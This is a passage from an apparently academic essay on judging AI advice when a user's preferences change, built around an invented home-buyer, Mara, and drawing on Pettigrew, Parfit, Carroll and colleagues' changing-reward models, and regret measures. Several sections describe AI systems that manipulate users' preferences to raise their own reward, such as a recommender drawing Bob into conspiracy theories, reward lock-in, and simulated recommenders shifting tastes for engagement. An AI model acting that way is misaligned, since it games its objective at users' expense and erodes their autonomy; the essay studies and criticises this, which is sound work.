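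The case for using only later preferences is that the later self has to live with the result. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so it would be odd to buy it because of his present tastes. But people like Cheragh have no single set of later preferences to consult, since what they will want depends on what they choose. Bykvist would count how you feel about a life while you are leading it. If we apply this to Mara's life after the change, the flat wins in both versions of variant C, by 75 to 50 if the change was coming anyway and by 60 to 50 if the house caused it. But she also leads part of that life before her tastes change, and Bykvist's principle gives no reason to ignore how she feels then.

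Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known examples for and against giving weight to earlier preferences. Someone who wanted for years to be a poet but no longer does seems to have little reason to write poems for his younger self's sake. But Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who means to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document giving the land away and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it. Many people feel that she should keep the promise even when the older man begs her not to.

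Erik's case may differ from the nobleman's because Erik's preference is a taste and the nobleman's is an ideal. Erik wanted to go to the theme park to enjoy it, so the trip loses its purpose if it no longer thrills him. The nobleman wanted to give away the land for reasons other than his own enjoyment. If this is right, an evaluator should give earlier preferences more weight when they express principles than when they express tastes. Variant C concerns tastes, which is a reason to take Mara's later preferences seriously for as long as she lives with them.

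Parfit also noticed that people want some things only if they will still want them later. They usually want dessert, for example, only if they will still want it when it arrives. If Mara's wish for the house is like this, 80 is the wrong number for the history in which her tastes change. If she had been asked at acceptance to rate ten years in the house, nine of them spent wishing she were in town, she might have said 60. If she still valued the flat at 60, her earlier preferences would no longer favour the house, and the flat would win at any weight below 1. An assistant won't discover this if it only asks how much she wants the house.

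### Asking which preferences she would rather have

Ullmann-Margalit suggests using higher-order preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have. The standard example is Frankfurt's drug addict, who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. In a subtler case from Pettigrew, Giang values seriousness in everything he does, but would like to care about it slightly less and enjoy frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He can change this by spending time with her. If an app introduced them and he became less serious, his earlier self would have little reason to object.

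Before recommending the house, the assistant could ask Mara how she would feel about becoming someone who longs for the town. If she is happy to let her tastes develop, that supports giving her later preferences more weight. If she dreads the change, she has a reason to protect her earlier ones.

Her answer can't settle the matter, because it may change too. The philosopher Voorhoeve argues that having the preferences we want to have is centrally important in human life, but that changes in these higher-order preferences make it very hard to measure welfare by them. Strohmaier and Messerli question why higher-order preferences should have more authority than ordinary ones. People can be wrong about which desires would be good for them. Someone may wish they wanted a settled family life, come to want it, and be miserable. They report that parents' satisfaction with life, on average, stays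 below its earlier level for several years.

### Are 80 then and 50 now on the same scale?

The weighted sum only makes sense if Mara's earlier and later numbers use the same scale. For a single self, economists can derive numbers from choices between gambles. If the best home Mara can imagine scores 100 and the worst scores 0, and she finds the flat exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, the flat scores 60. But the choice of 0 and 100 is arbitrary, and the later Mara may use the same numbers for quite different levels of satisfaction. Pettigrew compares adding up such scores to averaging temperatures when some are in Celsius and others in Fahrenheit.

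In variant C, stretching the later scale matters in both versions. If the change was coming anyway and Mara's later scores should be 100 and 150, the house wins only when her earlier preferences get more than 5/7 of the weight, instead of 5/9. Shifting the scale matters only if the house caused the change. Suppose we add 15 to both later scores, giving 65 and 90. If the change was coming anyway, both homes gain equally, so the threshold stays at 5/9. If the house caused the change, the shift raises only the house's total, and the house then beats the flat at every weight.

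Pettigrew rejects several ways of fixing a common scale. One rule gives every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. On this rule, a man would value a lemon ice cream more each time he imagined a worse form of torture. Another method looks for things that a person values equally before and after. Pettigrew tests it on Aneri, who is choosing between working as a police officer and as a conservation officer, and who will come to value conformity more if she joins the police. Even if she likes chocolate ice cream as much as before, the value of a life in which she eats it includes the value of her job, which has changed. At most, the difference that eating chocolate rather than vanilla makes to the value of her life has stayed the same, which fixes the size of a unit but not the zero point.

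Pettigrew nevertheless thinks that a closely related method works. He also thinks the problem is easier within one life than between two people, because a person has more insight into her own earlier mind than into anyone else's. This is plausible for moderate changes like Mara's, but less so for people who say parenthood or religion made them someone new.

### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew also uses Aneri to show how much the choice depends on the weights. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. She would value police work at 10 if she became a police officer, and would still value conservation at 5 if she became a conservation officer. If her past selves get no weight, she should join the police as long as her present self gets less than 5/7 of the weight.

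The theory requires only that the weights add up to 1, so it gives no basis for calling 5/7 high or low. As further guidance, Pettigrew follows Parfit in giving more weight to selves that are more closely connected to the present one, through shared memories and beliefs and especially through similar values. This guards against alienation, as when a student who despises money studies business because he expects to care about money one day. Past selves can also have a claim if the present self benefits from their sacrifices.

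Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical help. In her example, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Closeness favours his present self, so he should commit the money. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity once she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits. Yet it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to the morally better preferences she will have in retirement. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate that too, and Burri's objection is that it can accommodate nearly anything. She still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory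 could do much better.

Freedom to choose the weights may be welcome in one's own decisions, but it is more troubling when a company judges its own assistant. If Mara's tastes were going to change anyway, a developer could defend recommending the house by giving her earlier preferences a weight of 0.6, and a critic could condemn it by using 0.5, without either making an arithmetic mistake. Mara is the fairest source for the weight, and the assistant should ask her before anyone knows how the recommendation turned out.

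Even the weights Mara herself gives to her earlier and later preferences may change. Suppose she gives 0.6 to the preferences she has at the moment and 0.4 to the others, as the idea of closeness suggests. At acceptance, the house scores 68 and the flat 66. A year later, the 0.6 goes to her new tastes, and the house scores 62 and the flat 69. She has applied the same rule to the same facts both times, but the earlier and later Mara still disagree about which home is better.

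Fixing the weights at acceptance, when the assistant had to act on them, avoids this. It fits the rest of the ex ante standard but lets the earlier Mara decide how much the later Mara matters. Weighting preferences by how long she holds them during the stay is more even-handed. If her tastes change after one year of a ten-year stay and each year counts equally, the earlier preferences get a weight of 0.1 and the flat wins in both versions of C. If her tastes change after five years, both sets of preferences get equal weight. This rule suits goods that people enjoy year by year, such as a pleasant home, better than it suits the nobleman's promise.

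### When the risk of changing matters in itself

The limit of 8/9 on q rests on the assumption that the chance of a change matters only because of the histories it might lead to. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, argues that this isn't always true. Mountaineers value a climb partly because they might fail. They don't want to break a leg, but a climb with no danger would be a different and lesser experience. Randell thinks risk adds value in the same way to many decisions that change a person. A new teacher in a school full of jaded colleagues risks becoming jaded herself, and may take pride in having faced that risk and still helped her students.

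The usual way of deriving utilities from gambles can't measure how much a climber values reaching a summit if the risk is what makes it worthwhile. She has to compare a gamble with a guaranteed summit, and the guarantee removes that risk. One could describe the outcome as "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb", but Randell replies that this description still guarantees success.

The point matters somewhat for advice. Mara might be excited by the idea that moving to the country could change her, or she might hate it. At q = 0.5, with equal weights and remote work secure, the house scores 8.75 higher than the flat. If the risk of becoming a different person in itself bothered her by more than that, the flat would be the better recommendation. The effect is probably small for most homes and nearly all purchases. An assistant that advises people on emigrating or joining a religious order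 should ask them directly how they feel about the risk of changing, since it can't infer this from their scores for the possible outcomes.

### What an evaluator could estimate

Some quantities in the weighted sum are easier to estimate than others. Mara's earlier preferences are fairly easy to establish if the assistant recorded them. Without a record, the evaluator has to ask her what she used to want, and Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people remember past experiences badly, including how much they valued them. The record should cover whatever the earlier or the later Mara might care about. If it listed only space, price and commuting time, it would leave out the silence and the concerts that later mattered to her.

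For her later preferences, an evaluator can ask her after a year. The assistant had to predict them, and the best evidence was what had happened to people like her. To separate a change that comes anyway from one caused by the house, it would need to know about people who chose flats as well. Suppose 60 per cent of those in houses come to prefer the town, but only 20 per cent of those in flats do. If the two groups started out alike, and anyone whose tastes would shift in a flat would also shift in a house, then 20 per cent change anyway and 40 per cent change because of the house. With equal weights, the house's expected lead is

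0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × (−2.5) + 0.4 × 5 = 9.5

so the house is the right recommendation, even though most people who take it will later wish they lived in town.

It is harder to put Mara's earlier and later preferences on a common scale. An evaluator could ask her at both times how much extra rent she would pay to have one home instead of the other. If money matters to her as much as it did before, the evaluator can use her answers to check whether the earlier gap of 20 and the later gap of 25 are in the right proportion. This comparison is enough if her tastes would have changed anyway. If the house changed them, the evaluator also has to judge whether Mara is better or worse off overall with her new tastes than she would have been with her old ones, which the rent figures don't measure.

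The right weight isn't a fact about Mara's behaviour, so data can't reveal it. The evaluator can still report the weight at which the verdict changes. For Happy Parent that is 97 per cent, so nearly everyone who accepts the method and the numbers will agree about the result. For Mara it is 5/9 or 1/3, depending on what changed her tastes, so people who agree about everything else may reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should have recommended the house.

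## When the system itself changed the user's preferences

Any standard that gives weight to the user's later preferences has a further problem when the system can change those preferences. In variant D, Mara valued the house at 50 and the flat at 60 until the assistant's material changed those values to 90 and 40. Without that material, she would have taken the flat and kept valuing it at 60. An assistant graded by her later preferences therefore scores 90 if it changes her tastes and 60 if it leaves them alone, although neither home has changed.

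Giving her earlier preferences a weight of w reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. The house then scores 50w + 90(1 − w), which is more than 60 whenever w is below 3/4. If the assistant could raise her score for the house to 150, that threshold would rise to 0.9. Her earlier preferences therefore need more weight to protect her from a more persuasive system.

### A model of people who change

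The usual model of an AI system that acts step by step is a Markov decision process. The system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the reward function change with the user's cognitive state, which means anything in her mind that affects how she evaluates events. The system's actions can change that state as well as the world.

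Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step

A DR-MDP has a reward function for every θ, rather than the single one in an ordinary decision process, so the same event can have several scores. In D, the house scores 50 under Mara's original state and 90 under her later one, and the model doesn't determine which score counts. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

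Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as one more fact about the world, with a single reward function that depends on it, only hides the choice of whose preferences count, though it might seem simpler. The modeller has already made that choice if the function scores each step by the person's state at that step, and otherwise still has to make it.

Cognitive states include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to count a corrected belief as a new reward function, but current methods for learning rewards from people's behaviour don't distinguish between them. A system trained with those methods would have trouble telling variant B from variant D.

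### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at 100. If the recommender stops, he returns to his natural state.

Suppose the recommender adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing earns 10H.

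| Steps | Always influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob is worthwhile for the recommender from the third step, and the advantage grows the further ahead it plans. But at the start, Bob didn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he later came to believe them.

Someone could accept the result because, if the numbers are right, Bob gains far more than he loses, much like the happy parent. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes his scores can be added up over time and that a score of 100 means the same to both versions of Bob. Letting Bob's natural self object more strongly the longer the influence would last might not rescue him, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep escalating.

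### Eight ways to choose the judge

To compare possible objectives, let r_t(θ) be the score that the person in state θ gives to step t. The person starts in state θ_0, is in θ_t at step t and ends in θ_H. P₀ is the probability when the system does nothing.

The table covers Bob, who starts in his natural state, and Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it does, he will dislike living as a poet.

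| Objective | What the system maximises, on average | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t) | Influence | Leave alone | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
| Final reward | Σ r_t(θ_H) | Influence | Encourage until the last step | Ignores what the person thought before the end |
| Initial reward | Σ r_t(θ_0) | Leave alone | Encourage | Holds people to their first preferences |
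| Natural-shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ P₀(θ_t = θ) r_t(θ) | Leave alone | Encourage | Gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r_t(θ_t), with θ developing exactly as it would without the system | Leave alone | Leave alone | Forbids good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | r_t(θ_t), one step at a time | Leave alone | Encourage | Can't plan, and misses later harm |
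| Privileged reward | Σ r_t(θ_p) for one chosen state θ_p | Depends on θ_p | Depends on θ_p | Somebody has to choose θ_p |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every θ must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Leave alone | Leave alone | Often allows only inaction |

Real-time reward looks attractive because people score each moment as they live through it. Recommender systems trained to maximise long-term clicks come close to using it, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Real-time reward gives a sensible answer for Derek, who would score life as a poet at −10 per step. But the problem in Bob's case is general. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and, once changed, can't return to the first. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the person if the changed person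 can reach a higher average score than the unchanged one.

Having the system plan less far ahead prevents forms of influence that take many steps or bring rewards slowly, but it can encourage others. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait earns a higher score now but leaves the user disillusioned with all later recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, while one with a longer planning horizon can account for that later effect. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

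Final reward relies on hindsight, and people do often judge better afterwards. But it gives the system even more freedom to influence users than real-time reward does, because the earlier Bob's objection of −100 drops out of the sum. Influencing Bob now scores higher even over a single step, since he looks back on that step and scores it at 100 if the recommender has influenced him, but at 10 if it has left him alone. In Derek's case, the best policy encourages him to write until the last step and then stops, presumably because his ambition then returns in time for the final evaluation, and the ambitious Derek admires his years as a poet.

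Carroll and colleagues say that ordinary training on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Collecting the rating after the outcome, as in *RLHS*, corrects for false hopes about the outcome but not for changes in the user's tastes.

Under initial reward, a system can't gain by changing a user's preferences, because nobody will consult them again. But Carroll and colleagues consider a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a user called Charlie wants and then train it to serve those wants over many conversations. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would soon have questioned them by himself.

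The system may also act to keep a person's preferences from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Suppose Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, and he later happens to lose interest. The best policy according to his initial preferences is to draw him back in. Asking him again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because if the system has kept his preferences the same, he will give the same answer.

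Optimizing for initial reward can even change people in ways they will hate. Derek initially wants to be a poet, so the assistant makes him one and keeps him one, even though each step is now worth −10 to him. He wanted the life of a poet rather than a particular state of mind, and once he has that life, he no longer wants it.

### Comparing the user with who she would have been

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against the no-system baseline, which in their model is the probability of each possible history of cognitive states if the system takes no action. A policy influences the person if it changes any of those probabilities:

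P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_H | policy) ≠ P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_H | no action)

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective does this.

By this definition, the assistant influenced Mara's preferences in variant D. In variant C, it depends on why her tastes changed. If she would have come to prefer the town wherever she lived, the assistant had no influence on her preferences. But if living in the house changed her, and she would have taken the flat without the assistant, it did influence them, even though it only gave an honest recommendation. The definition covers changes the system caused, whether or not causing them wronged the user.

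The baseline is also hard to define. Without the assistant, Mara might have asked an estate agent whose brochure had the same photographs, in which case the assistant changed nothing. For a news feed, it isn't clear what taking no action would mean. Carroll and colleagues admit the difficulty and think it calls for more caution in such settings.

They then use the baseline to define influence that nobody could object to. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total that policy π earns when state θ scores every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

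EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(no action) for every θ the person could reach

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, narrows the set of policies that pass. It excludes a policy if another passing policy scores higher on at least one reward function and no lower on the rest.

Suppose Mara would have taken the flat on her own. The assistant then fails the condition in D, because her original preferences favour the flat by 60 to 50. That seems right, and the tests of later approval and low regret both missed it. But the assistant also fails in C, where her earlier preferences favour the house by 80 to 60 and her later ones favour the flat by 75 to 50, because a recommendation fails if either set of preferences opposes it.

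The veto doesn't depend on how likely the later preferences are. If one person in a thousand who starts out like Mara comes to prefer the town, that state is reachable, and the assistant may not recommend the house to any of the thousand. The weighted sum, with equal weights and secure remote work, allowed the recommendation until the chance of a change reached 8/9. Passing the veto guarantees that a recommendation left none of the user's possible selves worse off by that self's own standards, but a recommendation that fails may still have been good advice.

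A developer could always satisfy the condition by building an assistant that never recommends anything. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no other policy satisfies it, developers should perhaps reconsider building the system at all. That is sensible for Bob's recommender, but it would be a poor reason to deny Mara a home search.

### Teaching and therapy

People often pay others to influence them. A music teacher who doesn't change a pupil's tastes at all has probably failed, and Charlie may have gone to the chatbot because he wanted to think differently.

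Another of the paper's examples makes the point with Bob's own numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she scores each nudge at 100. The mathematics is identical, but many people who think the recommender wronged Bob would be glad to have Diana's trainer. No objective that uses only these numbers can forbid one and permit the other. (Some people will object to the trainer as well, since Diana has asked it to leave her alone.)

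So whether an influence is legitimate must depend on something these scores leave out. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, and call for interdisciplinary research on how AI systems change preferences. In a companion paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest looking for the difference in users' preferences about their own preferences.

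One of their proposals is to ask users for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could tell her before showing it, as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. This would have helped Bob. It would help Mara less. She would surely have agreed to look at pictures of a house she might live in, but that wouldn't have meant agreeing to a shift of 40 points. Someone might also happily accept each of a thousand videos but be appalled at how the whole series would change them, so consent to each item isn't consent to their combined effect.

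Disclosure is a weaker requirement, since the system only has to be open about what it is doing. Some writers hold that manipulation must be hidden, which would make disclosure a complete defence. Ashton and Franklin disagree. They think people can be manipulated while knowing about it and understanding how it works. Advertising seems to support them, so although secrecy is a bad sign, disclosing a method may not make it any better. Mara, for example, could read a notice that the assistant had chosen its photographs for their effect on buyers, believe it, and still fall in love with the kitchen.

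Ashton and Franklin also point out that people care about how their preferences change as well as what they change into. Most people approve of self-development, in which they set out to learn or experience something and their tastes change as a result. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as someone else deliberately changing a person's preferences without permission, in a way that reduces the person's autonomy. Mara might welcome a weekend in the village as a way to find out what she likes, but object to photographs the assistant selected because they had worked on people like her, even if both left her at 90 and 40. This distinction comes closer than consent or disclosure to explaining what seems wrong in D.

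### Wanting to want something else

Ashton and Franklin's central proposal is that a recommender should learn users' meta-preferences, or higher-order preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure while wishing she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them more, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for them would change his preferences in a way he wanted. If it recommended only food he would have liked without its influence, he would keep a preference he would rather lose.

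Ashton and Franklin reject methods that treat any departure from the preferences a user would have had without the system as a fault. They want to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and knowing what caused a change isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

Meta-preferences can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. She may well want to be someone who wants to exercise, while he doesn't want to be someone who wants conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model can't express this directly, because its reward functions score events, not changes from one reward function to another. If they scored those changes too, the model could represent Bob objecting to becoming a conspiracy theorist as well as to the videos.

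The assistant would have to ask Mara before showing her anything. The material in D would look more like a music lesson if she said she had always felt too attached to the city and hoped to grow out of it, but it would be hard to defend if she said she liked being a city person. In the example, she only asked for help choosing a home, so the assistant had neither kind of permission.

The method needs care even when users answer honestly. Ashton and Franklin note that people with a guilty pleasure don't necessarily want to be rid of it. Charlie might have unhealthy thoughts and also approve of having them. A chatbot that followed his meta-preferences would then lock him into those thoughts as firmly as one that followed his ordinary preferences.

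### When the system produces the approval

All of these tests rely on the user's approval, and a system that can change her preferences may also be able to change what she approves of. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change her ordinary preferences with her full agreement. They don't know how easy this would be, but they expect meta-preferences to be more stable, since a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy.

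Pettigrew (2021) is less hopeful about large changes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* and shares the worry that higher-order preferences often change along with ordinary ones. For example, a man who adopts a child will probably come to prefer having a parent's preferences.

Pettigrew then describes a much nastier version of the nudge towards adoption, in which the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on a man who is firmly against adopting. He gives in, and comes to love the child so much that when he learns of the government's methods, he says he is glad it used them. He now approves of his life, his preferences and the process that produced them, yet the government doesn't seem to have respected his autonomy.

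One might answer that autonomous people must endorse their own preferences, and that this man endorsed his at the wrong time. Pettigrew asks what the right time would be. If endorsing a preference while one has it is enough, an addict who is content with his addiction counts as autonomous. If one must have endorsed it earlier, many people who have been through a transformative experience don't count, including ordinary parents who didn't want a parent's values until they had a child. It is also unclear whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each of the selves that make up her life. An app that limits someone to five minutes of social media serves the earlier self who installed it but removes an option from the later self who wants to stay on. Pettigrew offers no solution to these problems.

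An evaluator of AI advice may not need a full theory of autonomy. People can change without giving permission, but an adviser who wants to change them can ask first. If the assistant wrongly holds back, Mara can still ask for its help in learning to love the country, but if it wrongly goes ahead, she will no longer have the preferences that would have made her object. Both points favour judging the assistant by whether the user approved before the influence began, even though that test would be too strict as a general account of autonomy. The argument is weaker for Charlie, who may need help because he can't yet see that he needs it. Human therapists have the same difficulty, and rely partly on professional standards that don't depend on the patient's approval.

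Another useful check is whether the same method could have persuaded the user of the opposite equally well. A good explanation of why the house will be damp in winter couldn't have persuaded Mara that it would be dry, at least if she checked it. Photographs chosen for their effect could have made her love either home. The check is useful for arguments but too strict for tastes. A good teacher could have taught the same child to love chess or the violin, and neither would be manipulation, but the child or her parents had chosen the lessons. When nobody has asked for new tastes and the method would have worked equally well for any option, the user's later approval is very weak evidence that the system treated her properly.

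### Estimating how far a system moves its users

Applying any of this to a real system requires an estimate of how much the system changed its users' preferences. Early attempts used simulations. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed predicting these changes before releasing a recommender. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, inferred how preferences developed, and simulated the same users with a new recommender. To approximate having no system, they used a recommender that showed random items.

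Simulated users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a recommender could gain engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The researchers compared three recommenders. The first maximised immediate engagement, and the second planned ahead. The third planned ahead too, but it also had to score well by the preferences users started with and by those they would have developed if shown random items.

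| Preferences used for scoring | Immediate engagement | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with the added aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

When the recommender planned ahead, it produced the most engagement but served users' original preferences worst. With the added aims, it produced about 30 per cent less engagement and scored far better on the other two measures, though this is partly because it was trained on them.

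The figures are weak evidence about real users, because the 2022 team deliberately chose a setting in which planning ahead would lead to manipulation. Even in that setting, the learned model overestimated how well the recommender that planned ahead scored by users' original preferences, giving it 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. It still ranked that recommender below the one with the added aims. Ashton and Franklin call the choice of random items as a baseline pragmatic but lacking. It is an odd stand-in for life without a recommender, because people don't choose films at random.

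A simpler model shows how ratings can rise without a recommender learning much about its users. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes p and an item q as arrows of length 1, so that p·q runs from −1 (complete dislike) to 1 (complete liking). Each time she consumes an item, her tastes move towards it if she liked it and away from it if she didn't:

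new p ∝ p + η(p·q)q

Here η controls how quickly she changes. Suppose η is 0.1 and her liking for an item starts at only 0.1. If the recommender shows her only that item, her liking reaches about 0.74 after 25 rounds and more than 0.99 after 50. Maximising ratings is then almost trivial, because repeating any item she doesn't dislike will work. Dean and Morgenstern instead look for ways to recommend items while keeping her tastes close to where they began. That would protect Bob but would also stop anyone from learning to like mushrooms.

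More recently, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) has tried to limit influence without forbidding it. It argues that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, and proposes five constraints on a system that is otherwise free to improve the user's well-being. The system should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, avoid outcomes she will reject under her final preferences, limit how far and how fast it changes her, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, and keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

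The limit on change compares her expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy:

Δ_t = distance between E[θ_t | system] and E[θ_t | baseline]

The sum of these distances may not exceed a budget B, and no single distance may exceed a smaller limit. The baseline can vary: for an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing its pupils with those taught by a human tutor, which makes more sense than comparing them with pupils who had no lessons.

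For Mara, one could measure the distance by adding up how far her score for each home moved, counting each change once. In D, the distance is 40 + 20 = 60. In C, it is 30 + 15 = 45 if living in the house changed her, and zero if she would have changed anyway. A budget of 50 would rule out D and allow C. A budget of 40 would also rule out C if living in the house changed her. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the budget, and it is hard to see what could justify 50 over 40.

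The constraint on endorsement helps less than one might hope because, like the as-judged-by-themselves test, it passes the assistant in D and may fail it in C. If the assistant's material was accurate, the constraint on factual beliefs also allows D, and only the limit on influence could rule it out. Kanwal and Tran also accept that a baseline without intervention is a bad guide when someone's preferences were already developing harmfully, as in addiction, which a limit on change would then protect.

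Their paper is a formal sketch with no measurements of its own, but some of the experiments it cites come close to a real no-system baseline. In one, researchers randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 American election. Those who did so followed the news less, were less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Because assignment was random, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to Facebook, which no simulation can establish. But the experiment compares people who stopped using Facebook with people who continued, and both groups had used it before. If Facebook had already changed what they cared about, a break may not have reversed the change, and the comparison would miss that part of its influence.

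## What regret data can and cannot show

The company behind Mara's assistant doesn't know which variant she is in. It can see that she clicked on the house and accepted it, and whether she later kept or cancelled it. It may also have her survey answers or a complaint from her. Each record is evidence under some of the standards and nearly useless under others.

### Clicks and acceptances

A click shows what caught Mara's attention, and her acceptance also shows that she preferred the house given what she believed at the time. This is relevant only to the version of the ex ante standard that relies on the user's own beliefs. Mara accepts in all four variants, so we can't tell from her acceptance whether the estimate was fair or wrong, or whether her tastes were her own or came from the assistant. Her acceptance can't support any ex post judgement either, because she hasn't lived in the house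 yet.

Recommender research often draws stronger conclusions from such data. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe the usual story, in which a recommender estimates what users prefer and then finds good items for them. They point out that this story assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off, which is a claim about welfare. In their view, the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and it relies on old economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since contradicted. They therefore question whether recommenders have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

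Inferring what is good for people from what they choose can go wrong in two ways. Suppose Mara opens forty listings for farmhouses one evening and two for flats. She may enjoy looking at farmhouses without wanting to live in one. Or she may want one, but only because she mistakenly thinks the village still has a train station. Either way, a recommender trained on her clicks will show her more farmhouses. She will then click on more of them, partly because the page shows little else, and this will make the recommender's first guess seem right.

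A developer can check clicks against what people say on reflection. The developer could show Mara two pages of listings, one ranked by the clicks each home is likely to get and the other by what she said she was looking for. Once she has had time to think, the developer could ask which page was more useful, without telling her how either was ranked. Her answer would be better evidence of her settled preferences than her clicks. But she would be answering before she had lived in any of the homes, so the comparison couldn't show that the assistant had misjudged the future of remote work.

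### Returns and cancellations

Sending something back takes effort, so a return is stronger evidence than a click. It suggests that the user, given what she now knows and wants, would rather undo the choice than keep it. Returns are therefore relevant to the ex post standard that uses later preferences.

How often people return things also depends on how hard it is to return them. Suppose moving to the flat would be as bad for Mara as losing 30 points. In variant A, the flat is now worth 40 points more to her than the house, so she moves. In variant C, it is worth only 25 more, so she stays in the house and regrets it. If moving were as bad as losing 20 points, she would move in both variants, and at 50 points she would move in neither. Her losses of 40 and 25 stay the same however hard it is to move. A company could therefore halve its cancellations by doubling its cancellation fee, without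 improving its advice.

A cancellation record also doesn't show why the user cancelled. Mara could have left because of her employer or because of her tastes, and the record would look the same. Sometimes a user cancels even though nothing has gone wrong. Someone who rents a house for three months to find out whether she likes the country, and then leaves, has followed good advice. In D, Mara never cancels because she is happy with the house.

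### The Decision Regret Scale

Medical researchers have tried to measure regret directly for more than twenty years, often with the Decision Regret Scale. In *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (2003), Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues tested the scale on four groups of patients who had made different decisions. It measures felt regret, which OHRI, the Canadian research institute that distributes the scale, defines on its *Decision Regret Scale* page as "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision.

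Patients rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* sets out the scoring. The researcher reverses the answers to the two negative statements, subtracts 1 from each answer, multiplies by 25 and takes the average:

Score = (1/5) × Σ 25(xᵢ − 1)

A score of 0 means no regret and 100 means the most regret possible. The table gives invented answers for Mara in two variants, with the statements slightly shortened.

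| Statement | Mara in A | Mara in C |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree: 25 | Disagree: 75 |
| I regret the choice | Agree: 75 | Agree: 75 |
| I would make the same choice again | Agree: 25 | Disagree: 75 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly agree: 100 | Strongly disagree: 0 |
| The decision was a wise one | Strongly agree: 0 | Strongly agree: 0 |
| Score | 45 | 45 |

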